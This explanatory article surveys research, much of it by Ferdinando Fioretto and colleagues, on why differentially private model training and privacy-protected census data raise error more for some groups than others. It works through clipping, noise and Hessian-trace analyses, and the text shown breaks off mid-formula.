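# Ferdinando Fioretto on the disparate impact of differentially private model training

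## Private training and the discovery that it costs some groups more

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what a computation can reveal about any one person in its data. Engineers can build this guarantee into the training of machine learning models on medical records or photographs of faces, but doing so reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. A privately trained model can be nearly as good as an ordinary one for most people and much worse for a minority. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021), Tran, Dinh and Fioretto gave an early mathematical explanation of this disparity. Ferdinando Fioretto, who has since moved from Syracuse University to the University of Virginia, has studied such disparities since 2020, both in trained models and in public decisions based on census data.

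### How private training works

Empirical risk minimization is the technical name for the usual way of training a model. Take n examples, each with some features x_i (a loan applicant's income and credit history, say) and a correct answer y_i (whether the applicant defaulted). A model with parameters θ makes a prediction f_θ(x_i), and a loss function ℓ scores how wrong the prediction is. Training searches for the θ that makes the average loss on the dataset D as small as possible:

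L(θ; D) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

This is an average, so a group that makes up 1% of the examples contributes 1% of the terms. A model can do badly on that group and still score well overall.

The finished parameters depend on the data, and an attacker who studies them can sometimes learn something about the people in it. Differential privacy limits this by making the training random and then comparing two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person's record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible results,

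Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

Smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. Ignoring δ, at ε = 0.1 including your data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10, about 22,000 times. That is a weak guarantee on paper, though researchers in 2019 commonly aimed for an ε below 10. The δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often one in a million. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure".

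The standard way to train under this guarantee is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, thousands of times over. DP-SGD changes what happens inside each step:

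1. It draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient g_i for every example in it.
2. It clips each gradient. A gradient longer than a fixed bound C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it was. In symbols, g_i becomes g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size.
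4. It moves the parameters against the resulting noisy average.

Clipping limits each person's influence, so that no record can change the sum of the gradients by more than C. The gradients have to be computed separately because one person's share of a gradient computed for the whole batch can't be capped. Noise scaled to C then hides a change of that size. Averaging allows the model to learn despite the noise, because the noise is added once per batch while the signal that many examples share adds up. Tracking the privacy lost at each step gives the final ε.

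Suppose C is 1. A gradient of length 0.5 stays the same, but one of length 50 shrinks to a fiftieth of its length. If one group's examples tend to have the long gradients, that group loses most of its influence on the training.

### The 2019 experiments

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to report that, in practice, private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. They trained the same models with and without DP-SGD and compared the accuracy for each group. Their models are small by current standards (the face classifier had 11 million parameters), so the specific numbers are dated, but later work on the subject builds on their findings.

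The researchers trained a gender classifier on a deliberately imbalanced set of 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They also trained an age classifier on 60,000 faces and tested it on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. Smaller subgroups tended to fare worse under private training, and the groups for which the ordinary model already performed poorly lost the most accuracy.

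The language results are harder to interpret. For sentiment analysis, the team used 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, with private models at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99. After two days, private training had not matched ordinary accuracy, so the team made the task easier by appending to 90% of the tweets an emoji that indicated both the sentiment and the dialect group. All the models then learned the standard tweets almost perfectly, and privacy reduced accuracy much more on the African-American English tweets. The experiment therefore partly measured whether a model learns a cue that appears in at most a thousand tweets.

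Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users and found that the private model was worse than the non-private one for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about equal for users with large vocabularies, and much better for users with tiny ones. Private training helped this last group because the private model favors very common words, and these users use few others.

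The clearest figures come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The team cut the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. Without privacy, the model reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s. Private training therefore lowered accuracy by 20 points for the rare digit and 1 point for the common one.

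They then tested DP-SGD's clipping and noise separately. Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either one alone but fell to 77% with both. They attribute the drop to the scarcity of 8s. A random batch of 256 images contains only two or three, so the model learns the digit slowly and its gradients stay large. Early in ordinary training, their average norm was 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping shrinks these gradients to about the size of the noise. Under full DP-SGD, the average gradient norm for the 8s before clipping rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data. The model was far from having learned the digit and could not get closer. Training for longer did not close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but increased ε.

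These results are good evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence that scarcity causes it. The team chose the digit 8 because the ordinary model missed it most often, so the rare digit was also the hardest one. In their species classification experiment, reptiles were scarce in the training images, yet both the private and the ordinary model did well on them. The team wrote of "underrepresented and more complex" groups, which leaves open how much each property contributes to the effect. Later studies examined that question.

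### Measuring the harm that privacy adds

Accuracy is hard to do calculus on, so Tran and colleagues worked with loss. For a group a with data D_a, they define the excessive risk as

R_a = E[L(private; D_a)] − L(non-private; D_a)

where E averages over the randomness of the private training. This is the extra loss that the group suffers because the training was private. Writing R for the same quantity over the whole population, the excessive risk gap is

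ξ_a = |R_a − R|

and private training counts as purely fair when the gap is zero for every group.

Excessive risk subtracts the ordinary model's loss, so it measures only the change in loss caused by privacy, and a gap of zero doesn't mean the model is fair. Suppose a lending model's ordinary version has an average loss of 0.2 for one group and 0.6 for another, and privacy adds 0.1 to each. Both gaps are zero, even though the groups' losses are as unequal as before. Excessive risk can also be negative for a group that private training happens to help, like the Reddit users with tiny vocabularies. And because the gap is an absolute value, a group that suffers less than the population gets a positive score, just as a group that suffers more does.

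### Where privacy and fairness agree, and where they collide

These findings do not show that privacy and fairness are opposed in general. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed a standard of individual fairness under which similar people get similar treatment. Formally, the distance between two people's outcomes must not exceed the distance between the people, under some agreed measure of similarity. Differential privacy is a special case of this condition in which datasets take the place of people, the distance between two datasets is ε times the number of records on which they differ, and the distance between outcomes is measured by the log of the ratio of their probabilities.

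Differential privacy can conflict with group fairness, which compares statistics across groups. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, a 2022 survey by Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, describes a 2019 result by Rachel Cummings and colleagues about equal opportunity, which requires that predictions not depend on group among people with the same true label. Cummings and colleagues proved that no learner with pure differential privacy can guarantee equal opportunity exactly, unless its classifier gives everybody the same answer, which makes it useless. This is because a classifier that is exactly fair on one dataset will generally stop being so once somebody adds or removes a record, and a purely private learner that can produce a classifier from one dataset can also produce it from any dataset that differs by one record. Approximate fairness remains possible.

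The impossibility result is valid, but it only rules out a perfect outcome. It can't be used to predict whether a given group will lose one point of accuracy or twenty.

### Fioretto's route through school funding

*Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2020), Fioretto's first paper on the subject, proposed a method that adds fairness to training as a constraint, with multipliers that penalise violations, and computes the updates of both the model and the multipliers privately. Two papers a year later explained why privacy hurts fairness, one in decisions and the other in training. The 2022 survey distinguishes decision tasks, in which an agency publishes noisy data that somebody feeds into a fixed rule, from learning tasks, in which the training itself is private.

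The best-known decision task is Title I, a US programme that gives money to school districts with poor children. Each district's share of the basic grants is proportional to its number of eligible children, weighted by school spending in its state. Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, simulated adding differentially private noise to these counts. At ε = 0.001, an extremely strict privacy setting, the smallest districts in Michigan got about 500 times their proper share on average and the largest lost half of theirs. At ε = 10, the smallest gained 1% and the largest lost 0.001%.

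They attribute the problem largely to rounding negative counts up to zero. Noise can turn a small count negative, so this rounding makes small districts come out too big on average. That inflates the total and shrinks the other districts' shares.

Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, found a cause that does not need the rounding. Suppose noise turns a count of 10 into 5 or 15 with equal chance. The noisy count is right on average. But one divided by the count averages 0.133, where the true value is 0.1, because the curve of 1/x rises more on one side than it falls on the other. Any curved formula has this problem, and to a good approximation the bias is

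½ × (variance of the noise) × (trace of the formula's Hessian)

where the Hessian trace is the sum of the formula's second derivatives in each input, a measure of how sharply it curves. A straight-line formula has a trace of zero and no bias. A formula in which a district divides its own noisy count by a noisy total is not a straight line, and its curvature differs from district to district, so the bias does too.

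The work's headline figure, that some New York districts could receive up to $42,000 less than they should, is a shaky illustration of the theorem. In the plot behind it, small districts gain and large ones lose. But the trace that Fioretto and colleagues derive for the Title I formula rises with district size within a state, so curvature alone should favour large districts. The plot also rounds negative counts up to zero, which favours small districts, as the Michigan simulation showed. The theorem is still correct, but the direction of the errors in the plot comes from the rounding.

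Rules with a cut-off are unfair in a different way. US counties must provide ballots in a minority language when certain population counts pass legal thresholds. In simulations by Pujol and colleagues at ε = 0.1, Maricopa County in Arizona, with over four million people, was classified correctly every time, while Knox County in Texas, with fewer than four thousand, was classified correctly 63% of the time. Both counties qualify and received noise of the same size, but Knox is closer to the threshold. At ε = 0.01, a more sophisticated privacy algorithm reduced the overall error in the published counts by 30% but made the disparities between counties worse.

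Fioretto has stated the general point most bluntly in his talks. In *The unintended disparate effects of privacy in decision tasks*, Fioretto (2024) says that using private data as the input to common policy formulas "will necessarily introduce fairness issues, despite the noise being unbiased". He adds in the slides that perfect fairness is impossible for any non-linear formula. This is slightly stronger than the 2021 theory, under which a non-linear formula is still fair if its trace is the same constant for every district. In *Responsible AI*, a seminar at the University of Virginia, Fioretto (2024) presented the 2019 face and tweet results alongside the school-funding case and called the causes "still largely understudied", although he had published papers on them three years earlier. In another 2024 talk, *The Unintended Effects of Privacy in Decision and Learning*, he extends the argument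 to model pruning and the choice of training hardware, which can also affect groups very differently.

The talk on decisions describes the trouble as "not data-driven, but problem-driven", which is true of school funding, where the shape of the formula causes the harm, but not of training. In training, the noise affects the model's parameters, and its effect on each group depends on the curvature of that group's loss, which depends on the group's data. The survey by Fioretto and colleagues therefore lists properties of the training data as a cause of the disparity, alongside the clipping and noise of DP-SGD, and rejects the common belief that unbalanced group sizes explain it.

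## How clipping and noise raise a group's loss: the mathematical analysis

Tran and colleagues analyse output perturbation before DP-SGD. Output perturbation is the simplest private method to analyse because it adds noise only once, to the parameters of a normally trained model.

### Noise on a finished model

Let θ* be the parameters that ordinary training finds, and z the noise. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates a group's loss near θ* by a starting value, a slope and a curvature:

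L(θ* + z; D_a) ≈ L(θ*; D_a) + ⟨g_a, z⟩ + ½ zᵀ H_a z

Here g_a is the group's average gradient and H_a its Hessian, the table of second derivatives of its loss. The brackets ⟨ , ⟩ stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The noise is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the slope term averages to zero. The curvature term doesn't. If the noise has variance s² in every coordinate, the average works out to

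R_a ≈ ½ · s² · Tr(H_a)

where Tr(H_a) is the Hessian trace. The excessive risk gap is then about ½ s² times the absolute difference between the group's trace and the population's. This is Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper, which assumes a convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys). It is the school-funding formula again, with a group's loss in place of the funding rule.

For a linear model with squared loss, the approximation is exact, and the trace is twice the average squared length of the group's feature vectors, regardless of the correct answers y_i. A group whose feature vectors are twice as long as another's therefore has four times the excessive risk, however well or badly the model fits it. Tran and colleagues conclude that output perturbation is purely fair here if every group has the same average input length, but the average squared lengths must be equal. A group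 with lengths 1 and 1 has the same average length as a group with lengths 0 and 2, yet its average squared length is half as large. Rescaling each group's inputs separately can equalise the average squared lengths, but then the model's operator must know each person's group to make a prediction.

### One step of DP-SGD

Theorem 2 applies the same expansion to a single step of DP-SGD, and compares that step with an ordinary one from the same starting point. Write η for the learning rate (the size of the step), g_D for the average gradient over all the data and g_B for the average over a random batch. A bar means that the clipping has already happened, so ḡ_D is the average of the clipped gradients. After an ordinary step, group a's expected loss is about

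L(θ_t; D_a) − η⟨g_a, g_D⟩ + (η²/2) E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B]

The second term is the group's progress. Its loss falls if the overall gradient points roughly the same way as its own. Clipping changes the result by

η⟨g_a, g_D − ḡ_D⟩ + (η²/2) (E[ḡ_Bᵀ H_a ḡ_B] − E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B])

and the noise adds

(η²/2) · Tr(H_a) · C²σ²

The first part of the clipping term is the progress the group loses because clipping removes part of the average gradient. The second part depends on curvature, but it is multiplied by η², which is small when steps are small. Tran and colleagues found that other factors almost always outweighed it. The noise term has the same form as in Theorem 1, with C²σ² as the variance.

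The clipping bound C trades harm from clipping against harm from noise. If C exceeds the length of every gradient, clipping does nothing and the clipping term is zero, but the noise has to be large enough to hide the longest gradient. Halving C cuts the noise term to a quarter but clips more gradients. A very small C nearly eliminates the noise but also shrinks the useful part of the step.

The paper defines DP-SGD as dividing both the summed gradients and the noise by the batch size, but its theorem leaves the noise undivided. For the algorithm as written, the noise term should be smaller by the square of the batch size, a factor of about 65,000 for batches of 256. This correction doesn't change which group the noise hurts more, since it applies equally to all groups, but it matters a great deal for whether noise or clipping does more damage.

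### A worked example of clipping

In a small example, a model with two parameters is trained on ten people, nine in a majority and one in a minority. Each majority member's gradient is (0, 1), the minority member's gradient is (10, 0), and the clipping bound C is 1. The two groups' gradients affect different parameters, and the model currently fits the minority badly.

Without clipping, the average gradient is (1, 0.9). Clipping shrinks the minority's gradients to (1, 0) and doesn't change the majority's, so the average becomes (0.1, 0.9). The difference between the two averages is (0.9, 0). Its inner product with the minority's unclipped gradient is 9, and with the majority's it is 0. To first order, clipping therefore reduces the drop in the minority's loss by 9η, from 10η to 1η. The majority's loss falls by 0.9η with or without clipping.

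Clipping can even help the majority. Suppose the groups disagree about a single parameter, with majority gradients of (0, 1) and a minority gradient of (0, −10). The unclipped average is (0, −0.1), a small step that favors the minority. After clipping, the average is (0, 0.8), a larger step that favors the majority. The minority's loss is again 9η higher than it would be without clipping, while the majority's is lower.

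A rare group can have a small clipping term at every step while its loss still falls very slowly. If the minority in the first example is one person in a hundred instead of one in ten, its clipping term falls from 9η to 0.9η. But its ordinary progress also falls, from 10η to 1η, so clipping still removes nine tenths of that progress.

### Predicting which group clipping hurts more

Theorem 3 tries to reduce all this to a test on the lengths of the gradients. Let p_a and p_b be the two groups' shares of the data. Clipping raises group a's loss more than group b's whenever

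‖g_a‖ · (p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ (5/2) · C + ‖g_b‖ · (1 + p_b + p_b²/2)

where ‖g_a‖ is the length of group a's average gradient. This version comes from the paper's preprint, *Differentially Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021). The conference version has only p_a²/2 in the first bracket, which appears to be a misprint, because the proof leads to the longer expression. The theorem needs a smooth convex loss, a small learning rate and batches whose gradients vary little.

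In the ten-person example, the left side is 10 × 0.095 = 0.95 and the right side is 2.5 + 2.305 = 4.805, so the condition fails even though clipping plainly hurts the minority more. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the condition is sufficient for the harm but not necessary. But the test is very weak, since the minority's gradient would have to be about 51 times as long as the majority's to meet the condition, or about 500 times as long for a minority of 1%.

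The weakness enters late in the proof. Lemma 3, an intermediate result, implies that group a loses more whenever

⟨g_a − g_b, g_D − ḡ_D⟩ > ½ (‖g_D‖² + C²)

In the example the left side is 9 and the right side is 1.405, so the lemma easily detects the harm. To get a condition on lengths alone, Tran and colleagues replace each inner product with its worst possible value. The minority's actual lost progress is 10 − 0 − 1 = 9, where 10 is the minority's own contribution to its progress, 0 is the majority's contribution, and 1 is the progress that survives clipping. The worst case assumes that the majority's gradient points directly against the minority's, which changes the 0 to 9, and that the clipped average points straight along the minority's gradient at full length, which changes the 1 to 10. The result is 10 − 9 − 10 = −9, so the condition no longer detects the harm. *Disparate Impact in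 Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) traces some of the theorem's looseness to this step, which discards the gradients' directions, and its experiments confirm that the bound can miss real harm.

Theorem 3 supports the qualitative claim that groups with much longer gradients are at risk from clipping, but it is poorly suited to checking a real model. Tran and colleagues emphasise input length as a cause of long gradients. For a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer), the gradient's length is the input's length times the length of the prediction error, so it is proportional to input length if the errors are equal. The errors often differ, though, and a shorter input can then have a longer gradient. With two classes, an input of length 10 that the model classifies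 correctly with 99% confidence has a gradient of length 0.14, while an input of length 1 on which the model is split evenly has a gradient of length 0.71. Large inputs therefore put a group at risk, but so does being hard to learn, which was the factor that stood out in the 2019 experiment with the digit 8.

### Noise and uncertain predictions

The noise term is easier to compare across groups because only its Hessian trace varies by group. Noise therefore raises group a's loss more than group b's whenever group a's trace is larger (Theorem 4).

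For the linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, one example's trace has a simple form:

Tr(H_x) = ‖x‖² · (1 − Σ f_k²)

Here f_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. The second factor measures uncertainty. It is largest when the model gives every class the same probability and zero when the model is certain of one class (Theorem 5). With two classes, it is 0.5 at even odds and 0.095 at 95% confidence, so noise raises the loss about five times as much on the uncertain example if the inputs have the same norm. Tran and colleagues describe high uncertainty as closeness to the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another. A small change to the parameters can easily put a nearby example on the other side of the boundary.

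The formula does not include the true label, so an example that the model gets wrong with 95% confidence has the same trace as one it gets right with 95% confidence. Noise adds little to the average loss of either. A group that the ordinary model confidently misclassifies will therefore appear little affected by noise.

### From one step to a finished model

Theorem 2 compares a private training step with an ordinary one that starts from the same parameters. After that step, the two models have different parameters, gradients and Hessians, and the theorem does not cover what happens to them next. As Esipova and colleagues point out, adding up the terms for the separate steps does not give the excessive risk of the finished model. A small change in direction early in training might matter more than a large one that later steps undo.

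The second-order approximation also gets worse as the steps or the noise grow. The theorem requires a loss with second derivatives everywhere, which rules out networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero. Theorem 3 also requires convexity, and neural networks aren't convex. Tran and colleagues list the non-convex case as an open problem, though they report similar patterns in experiments where the assumptions fail.

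Another objection is that a group's loss can rise without changing the model's decisions, which are what a bank's customers care about. If a model's probability for the right answer drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the cross-entropy loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.22, but the decision stays the same. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues raise this objection in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022), and add that the Taylor approximation is loose for common classification losses. They analyze accuracy instead.

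### How far privacy can move a group's accuracy

Mangold and colleagues start from the confidence margin, which is the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. If privacy moves a linear model's parameters by a distance r, the margin on an input x changes by at most 2‖x‖r. If the non-private model's margin on x is further from zero than that, both models are right on x or both are wrong. For example, suppose the margin is 0.5 and r is 0.1. The model stays right on an input of length 1, because the margin can move by only 0.2, but it could become wrong on an input of length 5, where the margin can move by as much as 1.

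Averaging this argument over a group gives their first theorem:

change in the group's accuracy ≤ r · (the group's average of 2‖x‖ / |margin|)

For more general models, a constant specific to each example replaces 2‖x‖. This bound on accuracy depends on the same two properties that drive the noise term in the 2021 paper, large input norms and closeness to the decision boundary, but it doesn't require a Taylor expansion. Several standard measures of group fairness are weighted sums of group accuracies, so similar bounds hold for them.

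The last step is to bound r. For a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction), Mangold and colleagues show that the change in fairness is at most proportional to √p/(nε), up to logarithmic factors, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training records. Doubling the data therefore roughly halves the bound. They computed the bound for logistic regression with output perturbation at ε = 1. On 182,339 records from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, privacy could change overall accuracy by at most 4.9 percentage points, with 99% probability. On about 1.5 million records from folktables, which draws on US census surveys, the limit was 0.13 points. The private models they trained stayed well within these limits.

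This is reassuring for simple models and large datasets, and an auditor can compute the bound from the private model alone. But the bound doesn't cover the cases that started the field. The 2019 face classifier had 11 million parameters and 30,000 training images, which makes √p/n about 3,000 times larger than in the CelebA test, and it lacked the convexity that the bound requires. The analysis of DP-SGD also leaves out clipping. It assumes that no gradient exceeds a known length, so it can't be used to estimate the harm that clipping does. Like excessive risk, the bound covers only the change that privacy makes.

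### A theory for small neural networks

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, drop the assumption of convexity and analyse a ReLU network throughout training, but only in a highly simplified setting. Every input has two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random background noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, and all the features point in unrelated directions. The network has two layers, and training changes only the first.

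Their upper bound on a group's test loss includes an error due to privacy, which is proportional to

m / (Λ · γ · F)

where m is the number of neurons for each class and γ is the group's share of the data. F is the feature-to-noise ratio, the length of the group's feature, ‖u‖, divided by the size σ_n of the privacy noise. Λ, the clipping factor, is C divided by the typical length of the whole input, ‖u‖ + b, where b is the typical length of the background patch. From this Xu and Chen name three sources of disparate impact: weak features, clipping and data imbalance. A separate lower bound on the expected loss also rises when features are weaker or the group is smaller, which makes the argument stronger than an upper bound alone would.

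Substituting the definitions makes the roles clearer. The privacy error is proportional to

(m · σ_n) / (C · γ) · (1 + b/‖u‖)

In Xu and Chen's analysis, a longer feature leads to heavier clipping but also stands out better from the noise. The second effect is larger, so longer features reduce the harm, whereas longer inputs increase it in the 2021 analysis. The two results are compatible because the 2021 formulas treat the input's length as a single number and hold the model fixed for one step. Xu and Chen instead separate the informative part of the input, the signal, from the background and let the model learn. In their setting, extra length reduces the harm when it comes from the signal but increases it, as in the 2021 paper, when it comes from the background.

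They also disagree with Tran and colleagues, whose 2021 paper treats group size as a minor factor. In Xu and Chen's bound, halving a group's share of the data doubles its privacy error. In their test on artificial data, the strongest group had a feature of length 4 and 44% of the data, the weakest had a feature of length 0.5 and 11%, and b was about 2. Under the formula, the weakest group's privacy error is about 13 times the strongest group's, with a factor of 4 from its smaller share and 3.3 from its weaker feature. In the trained networks, groups with stronger features had lower losses, and the gaps widened as the privacy noise grew.

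Their evidence from real images is weaker. They trained a private digit classifier at ε = 3 with 3,000 examples of every digit except 5, and varied the number of 5s. Accuracy on the 5s was 97% with 3,000 examples, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. That fits the theory, but any classifier is likely to do worse on a digit with only 100 training examples. They report no non-private model trained on the same data, so the figures don't show how much of the drop is due to privacy.

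## What experiments show about the causes

Tran and colleagues tested their formulas on eight small tabular datasets. The tasks include predicting who earns a high income, who defaults on a loan and which wines are good. Each dataset has two groups, such as men and women, people under and over 60, or red and white wines. The researchers used logistic regression for output perturbation and a neural network with one hidden layer for DP-SGD. The default DP-SGD settings were a batch size of 32, a clipping bound C of 0.1 and a noise multiplier σ of 5. They ran each configuration 100 times.

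Under output perturbation, groups with larger Hessian traces tended to have larger excessive risk, and the link weakened as ε rose and the noise shrank. Under DP-SGD, the group with larger gradient norms had the larger excessive risk. Examples with large input norms tended to have large gradient norms, but this link weakened as training went on. Large input norms and closeness to the decision boundary were both associated with larger Hessian traces, and groups with larger input norms tended to suffer more.

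These are mostly correlations, and the suspected causes tend to occur together. An input with a large norm increases both the gradient norm and the trace, so the results can't show whether clipping or noise caused the harm. Each dataset also supplies only one pair of groups, and repeating the training 100 times averages out its randomness without adding more pairs.

Another problem is that some of the plots, according to their captions, show the excessive risk gap. With only two groups, the smaller one always has the larger gap, whichever group privacy hurts more. Suppose a majority of 90% has an excessive risk of 0.1 and the minority has 0.3. The population's excessive risk is then 0.12, so the gaps are 0.02 and 0.18. If the two risks are swapped, the population's becomes 0.28, but the gaps stay the same. A plot of gaps against traces would therefore show only that the smaller groups had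 larger traces. The accompanying text mostly discusses excessive risk itself, which is the right quantity for the test.

In one experiment, Tran and colleagues changed a suspected cause, input length, by rescaling each group's features separately to mean zero and variance one, and the disparity shrank. Rescaling equalises the groups' average squared input lengths, but it also removes any difference between their average features, which changes the non-private model too, so the reduction can't be attributed to input length alone.

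With the default DP-SGD settings, the clipped gradients in a batch of 32 add up to a length of at most 3.2, while the noise in a network with 200 parameters has a length of about 7. At the stated learning rate of 0.0001, the clipped gradients move the parameters by at most 0.00001 per step. Some of the measured harm may therefore come from models that had barely begun to learn.

### Does group size matter?

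The explanation given for the disparate impact in the 2019 experiments was that a group had too few examples. To test this, Tran and colleagues varied the ratio of the two groups in three datasets by leaving out examples, and saw no noticeable effect on gradient lengths or excessive risk. However, group size matters a great deal in Xu and Chen's theory.

The best evidence comes from Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*. They trained a network on handwritten digits and logistic regression on two census datasets, Adult (from the US) and Dutch, and changed the group sizes in each dataset. The table shows how much accuracy each group lost under DP-SGD, with ε between 2.7 and 6.6.

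| Dataset | Group sizes | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, balanced | 5,958 2s; 5,851 8s | 2s 8.5; 8s 7.2 |
| Digits, 8 made rare | 5,958 2s; 500 8s | 2s 7.1; 8s 68.1 |
| Adult, balanced | 14,000 men; 14,000 women | men 5.4; women 1.9 |
| Adult, original | 30,527 men; 14,695 women | men 7.4; women 2.8 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 men; 30,147 women | men 15.3; women 4.6 |
| Dutch, women made rarer | 30,000 men; 10,000 women | men 8.6; women 24.0 |

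Scarcity can clearly cause the harm. The 8s lost slightly less than the 2s when both were common, but nearly ten times as much when the 8s were rare. In the Dutch data, removing two thirds of the women reversed which sex lost more. But scarcity isn't required, since men lost more in the balanced Adult data and lost more again when they were the majority.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the direct cause is a large average gradient, which can come from small numbers or from data that is harder for the model to fit. They bound the error that privacy adds to group k's gradient in a single batch:

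error ≤ C/(b_k · ε) + (1/b_k) Σ max(0, ‖g_i‖ − C)

Here b_k is the number of the group's examples in the batch, and the sum runs over those examples. The first term comes from noise, and is about 12 times as large for the rare 8s as for the 2s because there are about 12 times as many 2s. The second term is the average amount by which the group's gradients exceed the clipping bound. The two terms together bound the error in the gradient, not the loss in accuracy.

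In every setting tested, the group that lost more accuracy also had larger gradients under private training, but this doesn't establish which came first. After ordinary training on the original Adult data, the average gradient norm was 0.08 for men and 0.11 for women. After private training, it was 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women. Large gradients may have kept the private model from learning from the men's data, but the gradients may also have been large because the model had failed to learn from that data.

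The Adult result also has a simpler explanation. About 31% of the men in the data and 11% of the women have high incomes, so a model that predicted low income for everybody would be right about 69% of the men and 89% of the women. The private model's accuracy was 68.7% for men and 88.4% for women. Private training had apparently removed almost everything the model could learn, and the men lost more because the ordinary model had learned more about them. Esipova and colleagues trained a larger network on equal numbers of men and women and got similar accuracies with private training, 69.9% and 88.5%, which were 10.6 points lower than without privacy for men and 3.6 points lower for women. Both results show that privacy can hurt one group more even when the groups are the same size, but neither is good evidence about gradient length.

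In *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020), Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues found disparities even when the groups differed only slightly in size. Yao and Juarez report in their survey, *SoK* (2025), that the accuracy gap in the 2020 paper's smile-detection task grew significantly only when the majority outnumbered the minority by 999 to 1.

These findings are compatible if the effect of group size depends on how much the groups have in common. In Xu and Chen's theory, each group has its own feature, unrelated to the others, so only that group's examples can teach it. Similarly, examples of the digit 2 don't teach a model to recognise an 8. But the features that predict income are probably much the same for white and non-white people, so the majority's examples also help the minority. The Dutch data seem to lie in between. When women became rarer in the data, even the ordinary model got worse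 for women (77.4% to 70.6%) and better for men (80.1% to 83.4%), which suggests that the two sexes need somewhat different rules. The private model was right about only 46.6% of the women, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The absolute number of examples from a group also matters. The limit of e^ε on one record's influence becomes e^(kε) for k records. At ε = 0.1, five people together can make any result at most 65% more likely, so a private model can't reliably learn a pattern that only those five show. This limit hardly matters for a group of thousands. Yao and Juarez describe a related theorem by Amartya Sanyal and colleagues that a private model can't be accurate both overall and on minority groups when the data contain many very small groups.

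Training time may also explain part of the disagreement. The slow learning that hurt the rare digit in 2019 takes many steps to show up, and the 2021 experiments used such small steps that the effect may not have had time to develop. None of these studies varied group size and the overlap between groups separately, so the explanation remains a guess.

### Clipping turns the step as well as shortening it

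The main correction to the 2021 account concerns clipping. When DP-SGD clips individual gradients, it usually changes the direction of the batch average as well as its length. Esipova and colleagues argue that this change of direction, called gradient misalignment, does the lasting harm. A higher learning rate can make up for steps that are too short, but steps that repeatedly deviate from the direction that would reduce a group's loss lead to a different model.

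In the ten-person example from the mathematical analysis, clipping both shortens and turns the average gradient, but only the turn favors one group over the other. The gradient changes from (1, 0.9) to (0.1, 0.9), which makes it about a third shorter and turns it by about 42 degrees. Shortening alone would reduce both groups' progress by a third, the minority's from 10η to 6.7η and the majority's from 0.9η to 0.6η. Turning alone would cut the minority's progress to 1.5η and raise the majority's to 1.3η.

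Esipova and colleagues tested the two errors without adding noise, using about 500 images of the handwritten digit 8 and roughly 6,000 of each other digit. They trained one model using steps with the unclipped direction and the clipped length, and another using steps with the clipped direction and the unclipped length.

| Error from clipping | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
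| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

Direction errors therefore did more damage, especially to the rare digit. The experiment doesn't show how much damage either error did on its own, because it had no unclipped model for comparison. The ordinary model in the team's main experiments scored 84.3% on the 8s, far below the model with length errors, which suggests that the training settings differed.

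Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors can't be fully separated. In the ten-person example, clipping reduces the minority's progress by 9η. Turning the step accounts for 5.7η of that reduction if you shorten the step first, and 8.5η if you turn it first. Direction matters more in this example either way, but its exact share depends on the order, which is arbitrary.

Their analysis gives a test for when direction errors hurt group a more than group b. Let θ_a be the angle between group a's gradient and the unclipped batch average, and θ̄_a the angle after clipping. Under assumptions similar to the 2021 theorem's, group a suffers more if

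‖g_a‖ · E[‖ḡ_B‖(cos θ_a − cos θ̄_a)] > ‖g_b‖ · E[‖ḡ_B‖(cos θ_b − cos θ̄_b)] + E[‖ḡ_B‖²]

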